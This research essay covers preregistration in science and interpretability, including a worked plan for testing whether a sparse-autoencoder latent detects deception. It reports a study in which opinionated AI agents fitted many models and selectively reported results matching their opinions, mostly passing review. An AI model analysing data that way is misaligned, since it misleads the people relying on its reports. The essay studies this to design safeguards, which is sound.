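In 12 of the 25 later trials, the treatment significantly improved some measure of heart health other than the main outcome. If the researchers had been free to choose the main outcome after seeing the results, about half of the 25 might have counted as successes.

Kaplan and Irvin considered other explanations for the decline. The new treatments don't seem to have faced tougher competition, since about the same share of trials used a placebo in both periods. But ordinary heart care had improved, which makes it harder for any treatment to show an extra benefit. They state that their comparison can't establish that registration caused the decline.

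Their list of trials gives two more reasons for caution. First, by a rough count, 16 of the 30 earlier trials measured something like blood pressure, weight or the width of an artery, whereas 21 of the 25 later ones counted deaths, heart attacks or other medical events. Preventing such events is harder than improving those measurements. This can't explain the whole decline, because among trials that counted events, the number with a benefit still fell from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21. Second, 18 of the later trials received their first funding before 2000, so registration probably came too late to affect their design, though it could still have stopped the researchers from switching outcomes at the end.

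### Registered reports and broken plans

Scheel and colleagues made a similar comparison in psychology in 2021. Of the hypotheses they checked, 96% received support in standard papers, compared with 44% in registered reports. Some of this gap must come from null results that researchers would otherwise have left unpublished or analyzed until they became positive. But researchers choose which studies to submit as registered reports, and many of these were replications. People often run replications because they doubt the original finding, which would lower the success rate in any format.

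Researchers who expect a spectacular result also have a reason to avoid registered reports, because the most prestigious journals don't offer them. Scheel made this point at a Royal Society workshop, according to PLOS Blogs' *Study Preregistration and Avoiding the Methods Fetish/Demonization Trap*.

Researchers don't always follow the plans they record. The same post summarizes a study by Claesen and colleagues of the first 27 studies to earn a preregistration badge from the journal *Psychological Science*. Only 3 either followed the plan or disclosed every departure. Fourteen reported analyses that weren't in the plan, and only 3 of those disclosed this. Five omitted planned results, and 2 of those explained why. Some of the other departures were trivial or debatable.

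The plan's level of detail also seems to matter. Brodeur and colleagues looked for signs of p-hacking in economics trials and found no difference between preregistered trials and the rest, but trials with a full analysis plan seemed to have less p-hacking.

These researchers chose whether to preregister, and those who did may have been more careful to begin with. Still, the comparisons suggest that a plan does little if it is vague or if no reader checks it.

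### Booked predictions about a maze

Interpretability researchers have sometimes recorded predictions without a full analysis plan. In 2023, Alex Turner's team studied a 15-layer network that steers a mouse through a maze toward a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner. Team members each wrote down predictions throughout the project, and they invited readers to do the same before the results were published. They also promised to share the results even if they were unimpressive.

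One question was about the probability that a linear probe halfway through the network could locate the cheese with more than 70% accuracy. Another was about the probability that the team could change the network's activations to make the mouse reach the cheese 50%, 70%, 90% or 99% less often, without much reducing its visits to the corner.

When forecasts are numerical probabilities, anyone can calculate how good they were. A common measure is the Brier score, (q − y)², where q is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who gave the probe a 90% chance of working scores 0.01 if it works and 0.81 if it fails, while a 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way. If a forecaster's average over many questions is 0.25 or higher, their understanding of the network was no more useful for prediction than answering 50% every time.

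Recording forecasts in advance is a good defense against hindsight bias, the feeling of having known the answer all along. It protects less against flexible analysis, because a forecast doesn't commit the team to a particular method. Several of the forecasting questions were about what the team "will conclude", such as whether the network combines one policy for seeking cheese with another for seeking the corner, and a forecaster could get those right by knowing the team well.

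### Predicting behavior on unseen data

A firmer test is to predict what a network will do with inputs unlike those it was trained on. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to judge whether strings of parentheses were valid. Two rules each gave the correct answer for every training string. Under the counting rule, a string is valid if it has as many closing parentheses as opening ones. The nesting rule also requires that, reading from the left, the closing ones never outnumber the opening ones. The rules disagree about "())(", which only the counting rule accepts.

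Li and colleagues used only strings like those in training to look for attention heads that distinguished positions where the order was wrong from other positions. Networks with such a head usually followed the nesting rule on the new strings. Attention patterns also helped predict which rule a network would follow when the predictor had been fitted only on other networks.

To test whether these heads carry out the nesting rule, the researchers forced every head to spread its attention evenly. Networks with one type of head then followed the rule less closely, as expected. Networks with the other, far more common type followed it *more* closely, so those heads had been hindering it. The change lowered accuracy on ordinary strings by only 0.6% on average.

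A pattern can predict behavior well without causing it, so a plan has to specify whether it will test prediction or causation. The study made predictions in the statistical sense, on held-out networks, which is different from recording them in advance. The study also needed hundreds of networks trained on the same task, and nobody has such a set of large language models.

### Two explanations of one task

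Recording predictions wouldn't prevent every mistake. For example, researchers disagreed about how small networks had learned to combine permutations (reorderings of a list). Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed that the networks represent permutations as matrices and multiply them. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, concluded instead that the networks sort permutations into sets called cosets. One coset might contain all the permutations that move the first item to third place.

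Both studies passed peer review. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) later found that each had correctly described individual neurons but lacked a precise account of how the neurons work together. The researchers turned their explanation into a program that proves a minimum accuracy for a network. For permutations of five items, the proof took 0.75 seconds on average, versus 2.20 seconds for a brute-force check. An explanation that makes the proof faster must contain real information about the network. The researchers also found, by inspection, that their explanation didn't hold for some of their 100 networks.

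If both of the earlier teams had preregistered, they would probably still have disagreed, because each had seen something real and their methods made the findings hard to compare. A joint plan might have helped, because the teams would have had to name a measurement for which their explanations predicted different results.

In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) use this case to argue for supplementing peer review with a public platform. Researchers could post replications, failed attempts and small corrections there at any time, and trace each claim back to its evidence and assumptions. An automated system could flag whether a hypothesis was preregistered or came after the results. Guidelines would come from the discussions and remain open to revision.

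Much of this reviewing already happens, but in places that someone who reads only the paper would miss. For example, Lan and colleagues mention a forum comment reporting that a researcher had used a stricter method to retest the circuit that completes sentences about Mary and John, and had recovered only fractions of the original effect.

The proposal has no track record. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that the platform depends on active users it doesn't yet have, and that checking other people's work earns little credit. They hope public reviewing profiles would give reviewers more credit. Continuous review comes after publication, so it can correct a selective analysis but can't prevent one.

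### Preregistered interpretability studies

Formal preregistrations of interpretability studies are still rare. The clearest examples date from 2026, and the researchers mostly kept their plans in their own version-controlled files instead of a public registry. Version control records every change to a file, but researchers can set the dates themselves, so an outsider can rely on the dates only if the file was public at the time or a third party held a copy.

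Many of the recorded predictions failed. *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026) tested a geometric property of latents in the language model Gemma and found the opposite of what it predicted. *Before the Choice* (2026) looked for signs that a language model represents its options before choosing between them. It ran its main test once, on 293 pairs of examples, and three of the planned comparisons failed. The researchers kept exploring afterward and found a more specific pattern, but they labeled it a new hypothesis that needs new data.

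*Natural Ungrokking* (2026), which studies rules that language models learn and later lose, marks each prediction as passed, failed or impossible to score. It also named in advance seven results that would count as refutations, and two of them occurred.

So these plans did constrain their authors. There are too few studies, and they are too self-selected, to estimate how often interpretability claims would survive such a test. Researchers also have more reason to publicize a preregistration when a prediction fails.

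Passing a test can mean very little if a pass was already likely. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) required one effect to be smaller than 0.10, on the scale of the model's output scores, for at least seven of eight prompt templates. The largest value was 0.018, but the researchers disclose that they set the limit after an exploratory analysis, which made a pass likely. Their rules also required every other criterion to be met, and one wasn't, so they kept the broader result labeled as exploratory.

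A threshold can also be useless if nobody works out what chance would produce. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (2026) predicted that two ways of finding the most important step in an agent's work would disagree 40% to 75% of the time. They disagreed in 68 of 70 cases, or 97.1%, and the researchers first recorded this as confirming the direction of their prediction. But two random choices from 35 steps would disagree just as often:

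1 − 1/35 ≈ 97.1%

When the researchers realized that their null model gave about the same figure, they withdrew the criterion.

A dated file is a more reliable record of what researchers planned than their memory. *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (2026), a paper about AI systems that write simulators, contains an audit of its own claims about what the researchers had planned. The paper had described one problem as "the pre-registered risk", but no text written before the result mentioned that problem.

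### The case for exploring freely

Some researchers think such plans suit a more mature science. In *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, Olah and Jermyn argue that testing hypotheses against each other makes sense when the right one is probably among them. A nineteenth-century physicist who listed the Sun's possible energy sources would have left out nuclear fusion, and carefully testing those listed would not have helped. In interpretability, even the concept of a feature is in dispute, so they think researchers first have to look closely at networks to find out which hypotheses are worth testing.

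They also distrust numbers that nobody fully understands. In their own work on dictionaries, summary statistics made one training method look promising, and they found a problem with it only when they inspected the features. The method would presumably have passed a preregistered test based on those statistics.

One proposed standard for a trustworthy observation is the "signal of structure", a pattern too detailed to be noise or an artifact of measurement. Its main example is Robert Hooke's drawings of cells under a microscope. The drawings would be convincing even if Hooke had looked at hundreds of dull specimens without reporting them.

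This argument is good for some discoveries, but it works less well for a latent whose top twenty passages include six about deception, because a pattern that simple could arise by chance. A detailed pattern can also come from somewhere other than the network, as Olah and Jermyn acknowledge for saliency maps. They also warn that it is "exceedingly easy to fool oneself" with qualitative research.

Christopher Potts, a Stanford linguist who helped create *AxBench*, sympathizes with them up to a point. He fears that fixed benchmarks could keep researchers refining old ideas. But linguistics has worked in this exploratory way for decades, and Noam Chomsky's "Minimalist Program" of 1995 is still a research program rather than a finished theory. Without shared tests, Potts argues, a field follows fashion. Well-known groups get attention whatever they do, and an unknown researcher with a strange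 idea that works has no quick way to prove it. He proposes making benchmarks cheap and replacing them often. *AxBench* took a few months and little money to build.

Another objection is that preregistration can't repair a weak theory. Besançon, Nosek and colleagues (2024), in *Merits and Limits of Preregistration for Visualization Research*, accept that it neither replaces good theories nor shows how to develop them. For example, the claim "the model represents deception" is compatible with almost any result, and preregistering it doesn't make it more precise.

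*HiPACE* (2026) shows that a failed prediction can be hard to interpret even when the theory behind it includes a theorem. The study concerns feature absorption, in which a latent for a general concept stays inactive on cases that a more specific latent has taken over. The researchers predicted a negative correlation across 50 families of related words but found a correlation of +0.41. However, the theorem was about how many members of a family are active, and the test used the size of the family as a stand-in. The plan kept the researchers from reporting a success, but the result didn't show whether the theory was wrong or family size was a poor stand-in.

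Researchers can both preregister and explore, as long as they don't present one as the other. Besançon and colleagues consider preregistration valuable for controlled experiments and benchmarks, but are less sure of its value for design work, where the goal changes along the way. Researchers don't need a plan to browse a dictionary for interesting latents, but they do need one to claim that a particular latent detects deception, especially if someone intends to use it as a detector.

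### When an analysis costs $1.68

In a clinical trial, the data don't exist yet when the researcher registers the plan, but someone studying a public language model could run the whole study before registering it. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) therefore proposes writing the plan for a model that hasn't been released yet.

This works for general claims, such as that a certain kind of probe will beat another. It can't test a claim about a single latent, such as latent 2,917, which exists in only one dictionary of one model. For a claim like that, someone else could write the test prompts after the plan is public. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) describes a weaker safeguard. Its plans for several language models were frozen before the weights were downloaded, and it cites the creation times of the files as confirmation. But the models were already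 public, so outsiders have to trust that nobody had tried them elsewhere.

AI agents make the problem worse because they can try many alternative analyses cheaply. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) had Claude agents analyze real datasets on four disputed questions, such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models in ten rounds and chose one to report. Each agent's run took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68, so a researcher could run sixty such agents and fit 6,000 models for roughly $100.

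The agents' instructions differed only in one paragraph, which gave them an opinion on the question. All were told to be rigorous, and none was told to reach a particular answer. In the first round, agents with opposite opinions got nearly identical results. Their results then diverged, partly because they tried different models and partly because they chose to report results that fit their opinions. On immigration, the final gap was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views. A smaller gap appeared even after Miao and colleagues had shuffled the data to remove any real relationship.

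Reviewers saw nothing wrong with most of the reports. An AI reviewer passed 86% of the 160 reports, and a majority of the human expert panel passed 78% of a sample of 40. Each analysis was defensible, and the problem was how the agents had arrived at it. Specifying in advance which quantity to estimate left a similar gap, which again suggests that a plan has to cover the whole analysis.

One advantage agents do have over people is that they can log everything they try. Miao and colleagues use this to estimate an "m-value", the chance that another reasonable analysis of the same data would have led to a conclusion at least as extreme. When they applied it to the analyses reported by the human teams who had studied immigration, 13.5% fell in the most extreme 5%. The m-value depends on which analyses the agents consider reasonable, though, so if they all make the same mistake, a correct analysis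 will look extreme.

Telling an agent to predict its results isn't enough either if it can keep trying new hypotheses until one passes. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), an agent has to write down the expected result of each experiment before running it. If the experiment fails, the agent forms a new hypothesis and tries again. This is a sensible way to search for explanations, but if each wrong hypothesis has a 5% chance of passing, the probability that at least one of 20 passes in independent tests is about 64%.

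A plan for an AI agent that analyzes data should limit the number of attempts, require a log of all of them, and reserve some data that the agent cannot access for a single final test. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) offers a template for studies in which agents are the subjects. When an agent is the analyst, the plan should also fix its model version, instructions and budget.

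### A plan for latent 2,917

Suppose a researcher has explored a dictionary and believes that latent 2,917 responds to deception. The main rival is that it responds to any statement that conflicts with something earlier in the text. The researcher could register this plan:

| Part of the plan | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | The latent is more active when a speaker tells a consistent lie than when a speaker honestly corrects an earlier statement |
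| Held-out data | 200 new pairs of short scenes, one with a lie and one with a correction |
| Measurement | Highest activation on the speaker's words; a pair is a success if the lie scores higher, and a tie is a failure |
| Null model | 19 copies of the network with trained embeddings and random layers, each with its own dictionary |
| Threshold | At least 140 successes, and more than any of the 19 copies |
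| Stopping rule | One run on all 200 pairs, with no pairs added afterward |
| Refutation | Fewer than 120 successes |

Honest corrections are used here as what *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) calls hard negatives, cases that are easy to mistake for true examples. Someone who hasn't seen the latent's top passages should write the scenes and avoid words such as "lied" and "pretended". Before anyone runs the model on the scenes, the researcher checks that the lies and the corrections can't be separated by a simple word count.

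A small pilot on the exploratory data is also worthwhile, because it can show whether the planned test will have enough data. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) first selected twelve latents whose main tokens turned out to appear only 3 to 29 times in the held-out text, too few for its experiments. It then required at least 60 appearances. If latent 2,917 is rarely active on the exploratory lies, most of the 200 pairs will be ties, and the test will fail because too few pairs differ.

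The threshold of 140 is far stricter than statistical significance requires. Against the null hypothesis that lies and corrections are equally likely to score higher, 114 successes (57%) would be significant at the 0.05 level in a one-sided test, but a detector that weak would be useless. A latent with a true success rate of 75% would reach 140 about 96% of the time, so 200 pairs are enough to detect one that strong.

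For each random copy, the researcher runs the same search that found latent 2,917, picks the best "deception" latent and tests it on the same pairs. If the real latent beats all 19, the p-value is 1/20 = 0.05. The 19 copies would take one graphics processor nine or ten days at 12 hours per dictionary, the time Korznikov and colleagues needed. A researcher who registers plans for five latents has to report all five, and would need 99 random copies with a Bonferroni correction.

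If the latent reaches 140 but a random copy does too, the researcher can't claim that training produced it. A score from 120 to 139 is inconclusive, and another attempt needs a new plan and new pairs. Below 120, the researcher withdraws the hypothesis. A latent with a true success rate of 70% would score that low less than once in a thousand runs, so bad luck would be an unlikely explanation.

Before running the test, the researcher should also write the sentence that will report each outcome, as *Located but Not Releasable* (2026) did for its experiments. One such sentence here would be "Latent 2,917 did not distinguish lies from honest corrections, and we withdraw the label." If the researcher later suspects that the scenes were too short, that is a new hypothesis, and the researcher can't use the 200 pairs to test it.
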